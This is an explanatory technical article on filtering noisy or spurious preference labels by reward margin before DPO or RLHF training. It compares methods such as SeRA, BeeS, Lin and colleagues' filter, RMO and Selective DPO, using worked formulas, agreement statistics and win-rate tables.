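# Selecting preference pairs by reward margin to remove noisy or spurious labels before alignment training

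## Preference pairs, implicit rewards and what can be wrong with a label

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as preferred (or "chosen") and the other as rejected. Alignment training uses many thousands of these pairs to make a language model's answers more helpful and less harmful. The labels come from paid annotators or another language model, and some are wrong. Other labels are correct, but the preferred responses tend to share an incidental feature, such as greater length, so a model can learn that feature instead of what made the responses better.

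Selecting pairs by reward margin is one way to clean such a dataset before the main training. A model that has already had some preference training computes each pair's margin, which is the reward it assigns to the preferred response minus the reward it assigns to the rejected one. The main training then uses only pairs whose margins lie in a certain range. Researchers disagree about the range. Some keep pairs with large margins, and others keep pairs with small or medium ones. Still others prefer to correct or reweight doubtful pairs rather than delete them.

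### How pairs are collected and used

Usually, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. Research in this area often uses three public datasets. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) published 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, known as the TL;DR dataset. For HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless"), Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with models built by the AI company Anthropic and choose between two replies at every turn. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They drew four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored every response for instruction-following,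 truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

The crowdworkers who labeled HH-RLHF could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues left out the comparisons with the weakest marks and treated all the others as equal, so the data doesn't distinguish narrow preferences from overwhelming ones. Computing a reward margin is partly an attempt to recover that information.

Training on pairs needs some rule that connects a label to a number. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r*, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

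$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route, fits a separate reward model to the labels with this formula. It then trains the language model to earn as much reward as possible without straying far from a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood before preference training. A constant β sets how much straying costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their starting point is the known solution to the RLHF problem, in which the best model π multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the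 reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which training averages over all pairs of a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected one *y_l*:

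$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms in the bracket is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the reference model's. The whole bracket is the implicit reward margin.

The margin also determines how strongly a pair affects the model during training, because the gradient of the loss weights each pair in proportion to σ(−margin). This factor is 0.12 at a margin of +2 and 0.88 at −2. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks against their labels. This is efficient when the labels are correct, but a wrong label can lead to some of the largest corrections in the run.

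### The margin and its variants

Suppose that before training, the chosen response has a log-probability of −45 and the rejected response has one of −48. After some training, these are −42 and −50. The chosen response has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 2, so the margin before scaling is 3 − (−2) = 5. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives 0.5, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a predicted probability of about 0.62 that an annotator would prefer the chosen response.

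The chosen response's starting lead of 3 does not affect the result, because an implicit reward measures only how far training has moved the model. The margin can also be positive when the chosen response has become less likely. If the two log-probabilities had fallen to −47 and −55, the margin would still be 5.

Papers define the implicit margin slightly differently. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) leaves out β and would report the 5, while *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps it and would report the 0.5. The choice doesn't affect how pairs are ranked, but it matters when a method combines the implicit margin with an explicit one, which is the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores from a separate reward model or a judge.

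Dropping the sign of a margin has larger consequences. A signed margin is negative when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses absolute margins, which record only the size of the gap. It describes a pair in which a reward model had labelled an incorrect answer as preferred, with an explicit margin of +6.2, while the language model's implicit margin was −5.5. The signs show that the two models rank the answers in opposite order, but the absolute implicit margin, 5.5, would be the same if the language model had strongly favoured the answer labelled as preferred. Of two methods described as keeping "small margins", one that uses signed margins can therefore keep this suspicious pair because −5.5 is very low, while one that uses absolute margins drops it because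 5.5 is high.

### Why every margin starts at zero

DPO normally begins with the model being trained as an exact copy of the reference model. The two models give each response the same probability, so each ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the margin of every pair is 0 whatever its label. The predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair. Margins computed before training therefore can't be used to select pairs.

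The simplest remedy is to train the model before computing margins. Ko and colleagues train for one epoch (one run through the data) on the complete, uncleaned dataset and compute margins only from the second epoch on. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) run DPO in several rounds. The implicit rewards return to zero at the start of each round because the latest model becomes both the starting point and the new reference, so they score responses by comparing the latest model with the previous round's reference. A drawback of training first is that the scoring model has learned from the same labels it is then used to check.

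A small helper model, trained on part of the data and used only for scoring, avoids a full pass with the large one. Zhang and colleagues took a similar approach, computing margins on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with checkpoints of models of roughly 0.6 and 1 billion parameters after one or more epochs of DPO. However, they also found that a pair's value depends on the model and that a pair which benefits one model can harm another, which is a reason for caution about using one model's scores to select pairs for another.

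Some rewards need no reference model in the first place. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses the log-probability of a response divided by its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), again multiplied by β. Its loss also demands that the chosen response win by a fixed amount γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

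If the chosen response in the example above has 30 tokens and the rejected one 40, their per-token averages before any preference training are −1.5 and −1.2. The margin before scaling is −0.3, so the rejected response scores higher, contrary to the label. Pairs can therefore be sorted by margin from the start, but at that stage the margin reflects only how probable each text is under the model.

### Faults that look alike

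A wrong label names the worse response as preferred. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, found cases in HH-RLHF where raters had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Raters can make such mistakes through carelessness or because they don't check what a response says. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to verify facts, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A scoring model that has learned the general pattern of the data should give a mislabelled pair a negative margin, and swapping the two responses corrects the pair completely.

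In an ambiguous pair, the responses are so close in quality that either label is defensible, and the margin should be near zero. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with one another on about 65% of pairs when both summaries came from the same trained model, and on about 80% when one summary was written by a model and the other by a human. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may be deference to colleagues, but it suggests that many pairs that seemed tied had an answer that a single quick reading missed. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence helped a reward model less than confident ones did, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

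Annotators may also label a pair without holding any opinion about it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to distinguish genuine preferences from preferences constructed on the spot, answers given without any view, and artefacts of the question. In the human feedback datasets PRISM and PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the verdicts depend on which annotators are included, but not that the new verdicts are better. Detecting labels that don't reflect a genuine preference requires asking the same person repeated or reworded questions, whereas Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, usually collected a single label per comparison.

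Annotators can also disagree honestly, each holding a stable view and reporting it faithfully. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sources of disagreement in human-labelled preference data into ten categories. It traces most cases to underspecified tasks or response style, which contradicts the common assumption that disagreement is simple noise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not.

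Margins don't distinguish disagreement between annotators from labelling mistakes. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of A. Every pair with the minority's label then has a margin of −0.85, just as a mislabelled pair would. A filter that removes pairs with negative margins would delete the minority view and leave a dataset that seems unanimous.

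The remaining fault is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the labels in the training data without making a response better. Length is the usual example. Ko and colleagues note that even unambiguous pairs can teach a model to favour such a feature. Each label can be correct while the collection as a whole is skewed, so re-reading the pairs one at a time will not reveal the problem. A model that has learned the shortcut should also give large positive margins to the pairs that fit it, which puts them at the opposite end of the scale from wrong labels. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by including strong and weak models from the same series in their pool, so that one writing style appears in both good and bad responses.

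### How often annotators agree

Most published figures measure agreement, which combines the effects of all these causes except spurious features. Besides the three datasets, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, also reports agreement, both among about 40 screened contractors and among a separate group whose labels were not used for training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares the original human labels with a second round of labels produced by language models under human guidance.

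| Data | Year | Who agrees with whom | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 2020 | Labelers with each other | 72% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| TL;DR, one subset | 2020 | Labelers with researchers | 77% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| TL;DR, same subset | 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
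| InstructGPT | 2022 | Held-out labelers with each other | 77.3% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% | Bai and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback and three test sets | 2023 | GPT-4 with single humans, ties allowed | 59.7% | Cui and colleagues |
| Skywork, objective tasks | 2025 | New labels with original ones | 87% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
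| Skywork, subjective tasks | 2025 | New labels with original ones | 77% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

Random guessing between two responses would produce 50% agreement. The UltraFeedback comparison allowed ties, which lowers that to 33%, so its 59.7% agreement is better than it looks next to the other figures. Human annotators in that comparison agreed with one another at similar rates, between 54.7% and 58.1%, and GPT-4 matched the majority of three humans 68.6% of the time. The 63% for HH-RLHF comes from about 320 test pairs that Bai and colleagues suspected were harder than average.

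None of these rates is an error rate. If every TL;DR pair had one right answer and labelers made mistakes independently and equally often, 72% agreement would mean that each labeler was wrong about 17% of the time. But Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to hard and subjective comparisons, so plain mistakes probably account for only part of that 17%.

Song and colleagues checked HH-RLHF directly for errors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown each pair beside a similar one with a conflicting label, found errors in 14.9% of randomly drawn training pairs and 18.4% of randomly drawn test pairs. The rate depends heavily on the judge. Two further models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, also judged the test pairs, and all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. Gemini alone confirmed 191 test errors, at least two judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed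 38. Around 15% is a fair working estimate for HH-RLHF, but it is very uncertain and does not carry over to datasets with other annotators and instructions.

### Win rates with a language model as judge

Researchers mostly use win rates to measure whether selection has helped. The newly trained model and a fixed opponent answer the same prompts, and a strong language model picks the better answer to each. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the new model wins. On the widely used benchmark AlpacaEval, for example, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2 also offers a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' bias toward long answers.

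Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which summary was better roughly as often as people agreed with each other. In a close comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. In a lopsided one, the rates were 85% to 86% and 87%. But GPT-4's choices also depended on the wording of the prompt. In the close comparison, humans preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 47% of the time with a plain prompt and 54% when also asked which summary was more concise.

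Changing the judge can shift a win rate by almost nine points. On the same 266 comparisons, Cui and colleagues obtained an average win rate of 67.3% from GPT-4, 76.1% from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 64.3% from human majority votes. Win rates are therefore comparable only when the judge, the opponent and the prompts are the same, and a lead of two or three points is weak evidence by itself. GPT-4 also wrote UltraFeedback's labels, so if it judges the trained model too, a selection method can score well by bringing the model closer to GPT-4's preferences, including its mistaken ones.

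## The case for keeping pairs with large margins

Researchers who favour large margins start from the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that one is preferred. When the preferred response leads by 3, its label is probably right, but when it leads by only 0.2, that probability is just 55%. DPO treats both labels as certain, so keeping only large-margin pairs brings the data closer to what it assumes.

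Models may also learn more from clear pairs. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model learns preferences best from pairs with an explicit, well-defined preference. They contrast this with ordinary representation learning, where similar examples from different classes sharpen a model's distinctions. Ko and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to learn the dominant pattern in their data first and memorise wrong labels and minor features later. A pair with a large margin after one epoch therefore probably fits the dominant pattern, and further training on such pairs alone gives the model fewer wrong labels and minor features to memorise.

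The mildest version of this view requires only a positive margin. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the preferred one, and it recommends removing those pairs. That figure measures disagreement with a reward model and includes ties, so the share of wrong labels could be much lower. Most of the methods below are stricter, ranking all the pairs and keeping only those at the top.

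### How SeRA selects pairs

SeRA (Self-Reviewing and Alignment), the method of Ko and colleagues, uses the model in training as its own scoring model. In the main experiments it runs for three iterations of one epoch each:

1. Train the starting model on every pair with DPO. The result is model 1.
2. Compute each pair's implicit reward margin by comparing model 1 with the starting model.
3. Sort the pairs by signed margin and keep the top 70%.
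4. Make model 1 the new reference model and train it on the kept pairs. The result is model 2.
5. Return to the complete dataset, score and sort every pair again, keep a new top 70%, and train model 2 on those pairs with model 2 itself as the reference.

A pair that drops out in the second iteration can therefore return in the third, but few do. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the two selected sets had a Jaccard similarity (the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.90. They shared about 95% of their pairs, whereas random selection would give 70%. The selected sets were also similar across models. The lowest similarity between any two of the sets for TinyLlama, Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B was 0.83, or about 91% of pairs in common. The margin thus seems to reflect something about the data and not just one model's quirks, although all three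 models were trained on the same labels.

A model that scores its own training data may reinforce its own biases. To limit this, Ko and colleagues average rewards over successive iterations. From the third iteration on, the reward is

$$r_t(x,y)=(1-\gamma)\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}+\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-3}(y\mid x)}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π₁ is model 1 and so on, and γ is 0.3. Suppose a pair had a margin of 4 after the first iteration and the second iteration moved the model by −1 on that pair. Its averaged margin is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = 0.5, so it stays slightly positive.

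With only three iterations, the averaging affects just the last selection, and only slightly. The sets chosen with γ at 0.3 and at 0 had a similarity of 0.94. Values of γ between 0.1 and 0.5 gave better final win rates than 0.7 or 0.9, which suggests that the latest comparison should get most of the weight. But that comparison measures only what the model learned in the second iteration, when it did not train on the dropped pairs. The margins of those pairs had little chance to rise, so the second selection probably repeats some of the first one's mistakes.

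Besides selecting pairs, SeRA creates new ones. The model writes four responses to every prompt, and the method pairs the response with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest. It then adds the new pairs with the largest margins to the training set. In the standard setting, they make up 30% of the set and restore it to its original size. Because the complete method combines selection with these new pairs, which are labeled entirely by the model, its results don't show how much selection contributed.

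### What selection adds by itself

In one experiment, Ko and colleagues trained TinyLlama on two human-labelled datasets with the second component switched off. The fair comparison is with iterative DPO, which also updates the reference model after each iteration but keeps every pair. The figures are win rates as judged by Claude 3.

| Method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.7 | 59.7 |
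| Iterative DPO | 63.0 | 59.6 |
| SeRA, selection only | 65.4 | 61.0 |
| SeRA with generated pairs | 66.1 | 62.7 |

Selection alone added 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and 1.4 on TL;DR. On HH-RLHF, most of the improvement over plain DPO came from the iterations and the updated reference model. The gains from selection are small, come from a single small model and have no error bars, so either could be due to chance. However, scores rose on both datasets, with 30% fewer pairs in two of the three iterations. On UltraFeedback, Ko and colleagues again found that selecting pairs worked better than using all the original ones, and that adding generated pairs improved results further.

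The complete method improved on iterative DPO more for small models. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it raised TinyLlama's win rate against its starting model from 64.5% with iterative DPO to 74.2%, and Pythia-2.8B's from 63.2% to 70.7%. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 89.0% to 86.9% on those prompts but rose from 81.8% to 84.4% on the UltraFeedback test prompts, so it is unclear whether the method helps stronger models when the amount of data stays the same. The method's advantage was also larger when the researchers deliberately swapped some of the labels, as expected if selection removes wrong ones.

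### SeRA's risk bound

Ko and colleagues support selection with a theorem about risk, the average loss that a reward difference *f* would incur on new pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(f)\le \hat R(f;S)+O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat p-p^*\rVert_2\big)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\tilde V\,\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{N}\right)$$

The first term is the loss on the training sample *S*. The second is the average distance between the model's estimated preference probabilities, p̂, and the true ones, p\*. The last term reflects the uncertainty from having only *N* pairs. It grows with the variance of the losses, Ṽ, and with *M*, which measures how flexible the class of possible functions is. The O notation omits constants.

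Ko and colleagues assume for simplicity that training drives the first term to zero with or without selection, and they argue that selection shrinks the other two. DPO treats every label as certain, which is nearly correct when the true preference is overwhelming and badly wrong when it is narrow. Clear pairs should also need a simpler function to separate them.

The argument is weakest at the second term, the distance between p̂ and p\*, because selection can observe only p̂. Suppose annotators would choose the labelled response just 30% of the time, but a model that has learned to reward length estimates 95%. If each estimate is written as a pair of probabilities that add up to one, the distance between them is √2 × 0.65, or 0.92. For a model that estimates 55%, the distance is only 0.35. Selection by margin would keep the pair under the first model and would probably drop it under the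 second. The argument therefore works only if large estimated margins already indicate large true ones. In their appendix, Ko and colleagues point out that treating a kept label as certain changes little because p̂ is already close to 1. However, this shows only that the model agrees with the label, and does not constrain p\*.

Such a confident but mistaken model is plausible. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin et al. (2026) study why implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones and conclude that seemingly minor design choices can substantially affect how a reward model generalises.

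The theorem also assumes that the training sample comes from the same distribution as the new pairs. Keeping only the top 70% of pairs by margin breaks this assumption. The second term averages over all pairs in that distribution, so the ambiguous ones still count after the filter removes them from training. The filter also reduces *N*, which raises the square-root part of the last term by about 20% unless the variance or *M* falls enough to compensate.

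The proof also has a gap. It ends with a bound that weights each loss by the model's own probabilities p̂, but the theorem is about the ordinary training loss, and no step connects the two. The bound is best read as a formal sketch of the intuition, and the evidence for SeRA's selection comes from its experiments.

### Noise shrinks what a model learns

In a different theory, Deng and colleagues treat the true reward as a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights ω\*. The labels follow the true margin plus a random error ζ, which could come from a careless annotator or a flawed reward model. This error weakens the link between features and labels, so training on the labels produces weights that are too small, an effect they call parameter shrinkage.

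If the true margin is 2, annotators should prefer the better response 88% of the time. If an error of +3 or −3 is added with equal chance, the effective margin becomes 5 or −1. The corresponding probabilities are 99% and 27%, which average 63%. The margin that fits this average is only 0.54, about a quarter of the true one. With errors of +1 or −1, the fitted margin would be 1.67. As the errors grow without limit, the labels become random and the best weights approach zero. Deng and colleagues derive the shrinkage for errors that are small compared with the margin.

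Selecting pairs with large margins increases the learned weights, for two reasons. First, an error is less likely to reverse a large margin, so fewer of the kept labels are wrong. Second, the measured margin is the true margin plus an error, and it is more likely to be large when the error is positive. The kept pairs therefore make the preference look stronger than it is. Deng and colleagues call this increase in the weights parameter inflation and propose using it to offset the shrinkage.

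The two effects need not cancel. In the example, a filter that kept only pairs whose margin plus error exceeded 3 would keep just the cases with an error of +3. Training would then fit a margin of 5, more than double the true value. Deng and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case, in which a model can separate all the kept pairs perfectly. Larger weights then always lower the loss, so training needs regularisation or early stopping to limit them.

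Deng and colleagues ran into a related failure when they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on large-margin pairs from UltraFeedback with β at 0.01 instead of their usual 0.1. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected ones fell from −600 to −4,600. The model got much worse even though its unscaled margin had grown by 3,000. It sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 dropped by more than 10 points, as did that of a Llama model trained in the same way. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the small β, which lets a model stray far from its reference model. They were able to avoid it by lowering the learning rate or stopping after one epoch.

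### Combining several margins in BeeS

The theory supports keeping pairs with large margins but doesn't specify which model's margins to use. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and the explicit margins of a separate reward model. Many pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones. By contrast, the implicit margins of two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely. They concluded that a small helper model can compute implicit margins for a larger one, and that no single source of margins is reliable enough to use alone. The first conclusion needs some caution, since close agreement between two models of the same family doesn't show that either is right.

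Their method is called BeeS, from "Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection". A 3-billion-parameter Llama model first trains with DPO on 2,000 pairs drawn at random from the dataset. Comparing this helper before and after training gives an implicit margin for every pair in the dataset. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters from the Skywork series supplies the explicit margin. BeeS then converts each margin *m* to a probability that the label is correct:

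$$P(m)=\frac{\min(\max(m,L),U)-L}{U-L}$$

Margins at or below *L* become 0, margins at or above *U* become 1, and those in between lie on a straight line. Deng and colleagues set *L* to −2 and choose *U* from the data so that very few pairs reach it. For two sources, the combined probability is

$$P=\frac{P_1P_2}{P_1P_2+(1-P_1)(1-P_2)}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule if the two sources err independently and either response is equally likely to be the better one before scoring. The table applies this result with *U* = 6, chosen here for easy arithmetic.

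| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | P₁ | P₂ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| 6 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 1.00 |

When both sources give a margin of 4, the combined probability is higher than the probability from either source alone. When one gives 4 and the other −1, the conflict lowers the combined probability to 0.30. This is lower than for the pair with margins of 2 and 1, even though both pairs average 1.5, so BeeS would rank the mildly supported pair above the disputed one.

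A margin of zero should be neutral, but the formula converts it to 0.25, which counts against the label. A zero margin counts against the label whenever *U* is greater than 2, which suits the stated aim of giving low priority to any pair with a low margin from one source. The last row shows an exception. A source at the upper limit contributes a probability of exactly 1, which overrides almost any low margin from the other source. If the other source is at the lower limit, the formula divides zero by zero. Few pairs should be affected because few reach *U*. Lowering *U* would make these cases more common. Adding a second implicit margin that closely tracks the first would also be riskier, because the two sources would not be independent and the formula would count the same evidence twice.

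Deng and colleagues tested BeeS by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 selected pairs from each of three datasets. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 83.3% on TL;DR, 90.3% on HH-RLHF and 91.7% on UltraFeedback, compared with 46.5%, 84.3% and 82.9% for random sets of the same size. On TL;DR, training on the complete data gave only 36.8%, so using fewer pairs helped even when they were chosen at random. This makes random sets a better baseline than the complete data. The lead over random selection on TL;DR is far too large to be chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, larger models also did better when trained on a tenth of the pairs, selected by BeeS, than on all of them.

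### One label per pair

Most pairs in these datasets have a single label, even when annotators would be divided. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, ask how much this distorts training. Let *d* be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let *p* = σ(*d*) be the share of annotators who would agree with the label. With many labels per pair, the loss would count both opinions in proportion. This is the expected loss. With one label, training uses the empirical loss instead:

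$$L_{\text{exp}}=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d)),\qquad L_{\text{emp}}=-\log\sigma(d)$$

Collecting enough labels to estimate *p* directly would be very expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that an evenly divided pair would need 97 labels to pin *p* down to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. They look instead for pairs on which the two losses are close. Subtracting one from the other leaves (1 − *p*)*d*, and they write the average of its square as

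$$\text{MSE}=\big[\operatorname{Var}(p)+(\mathbb{E}[p]-1)^2\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}[d^2]$$

The bracketed term is small when the values of *p* are high and similar. Lin and colleagues conclude that a dataset should consist of pairs with large and consistent reward differences.

The equation splits the average into two factors as if *p* and *d* were independent, but *p* is computed from *d*. Selecting large differences also increases the second factor, E[*d*²]. Without the split, the gap for a single pair is (1 − *p*)*d*, which is 0 when *d* is 0, rises to about 0.28 when *d* is near 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at 3 and 0.03 at 5. Pairs with large differences have a small gap, but so do ties, and by this measure the pairs to avoid would be those in between.

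The conclusion is better supported by comparing gradients, since they determine how training changes the model. The derivative of the empirical loss with respect to *d* is σ(*d*) − 1. For the expected loss, with the annotators' shares held fixed, it is σ(*d*) − *p*. The difference is 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 for a tie, 0.27 when *d* is 1 and 0.05 when *d* is 3. A single label on a tied pair therefore pushes the model firmly toward one response, while a full set of labels would not push it toward either. This argument for large margins is not in the original derivation.

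Lin and colleagues train a reward model on all the data, compute each pair's preference difference and keep the pairs with the largest values. The preference difference is an absolute margin, and the derivation assumes that *p* is at least 0.5, meaning that the label is the majority's choice. This filter therefore removes only near-ties, while SeRA and BeeS also remove pairs that a scoring model confidently ranks against the label.

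Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each and divided the pairs into fifths by preference difference. In the lowest fifth, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for fewer than 40% of pairs, and it matched the original labels less than half the time. In the highest fifth, it gave the same verdict every time for more than half the pairs and matched 83% of the labels. Labels are more dependable for pairs with large differences, but roughly one in six labels in the top fifth still conflicts with GPT-4's verdict.

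The effect on trained models was large. Each win rate in the table comes from GPT-4 comparing the model's answers with the preferred responses in the HH-RLHF test data. The best filtered sets kept between 40% and 60% of the pairs.

| Model and training method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
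| Mistral 7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The filtered sets beat the complete data by 5 to 11 points. These gains are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and report the best one for each method. But they did the same for the random subsets, and the filtered sets still beat those by 6 to 11 points. With 512 test prompts per comparison, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance in all four cases. When the researchers instead kept the pairs with the smallest margins, the resulting reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

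Reward models trained on the filtered data were not noticeably more accurate on test pairs than the others, but they assigned higher average probability to the labelled preferences, which Lin and colleagues count as better "calibrated accuracy". A model that is right equally often but assigns higher probabilities has mainly become more confident. This looks like the inflation that Deng and colleagues describe, and it suggests the benefit may come as much from a stronger training signal as from removing wrong labels.

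### Reward Margin Optimization

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) removes far fewer pairs. Its method, Reward Margin Optimization, filters the data, builds training batches that each contain a wide range of margins, and adds a loss term that pushes margins up. The filter compares the starting model with a proxy model trained on the whole dataset. It first deletes every pair whose margin is negative under the starting model and more negative under the proxy. If the margin here is the plain difference in log-probability, as it is in the batching step, then a fall in it is the same as a negative implicit reward margin. In that case, the filter deletes pairs with a negative implicit reward margin only when the starting model also found the rejected response more probable.

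The second step is meant to thin out pairs whose absolute margin is still small under the proxy model. The published formula gives a pair with absolute margin *x* this chance of staying in the dataset:

$$P_{\text{keep}}(x)=\tfrac12\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{x-\tau}{\gamma}\right)\right]$$

The experiments set γ to 1, and the main ones set τ to 14. With these values, the formula would almost certainly keep a pair with a margin of 10 and remove one with a margin of 18, the opposite of what the text describes. The sign is probably a misprint, because the main experiments removed only 6% of pairs. Margins in randomly formed batches had a standard deviation of around 140, so removing every pair well above 14 would have deleted most of the data. Anyone who reimplements the method should reverse the sign.

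Ru and colleagues also tested the filter without the other two parts, on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and pairs from HH-RLHF. The filter raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.1 to 3.7 points with random batches, but by only 0.04 to 1.6 points with the specially arranged batches. Much of its benefit therefore seems to overlap with that of better-mixed batches, which don't require deleting any pairs.

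### Hard pairs and the choice of cut-off

Large-margin selection could also work for a reason mostly unrelated to wrong labels. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) argues that some pairs are too difficult for a given model. Its method, Selective DPO, ranks pairs by validation loss, meaning their loss when held out of training, and trains on the easiest half. Because the DPO loss falls as the signed margin rises, this keeps the pairs with the largest margins. Training on this half outperformed all the competing methods on three benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.

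Swapping the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss brought only marginal gains, which suggests that the difficult pairs were not mostly mislabelled. This is not conclusive, because a group containing both wrong and correct labels would gain from some swaps and lose from others. But larger models benefited more from the difficult pairs, which fits the idea that smaller models lack the capacity to learn from them and is hard to explain if the labels are wrong. If capacity is the limit, the best cut-off depends on the model, and a filter tuned on a small model could discard pairs that a larger one could use.

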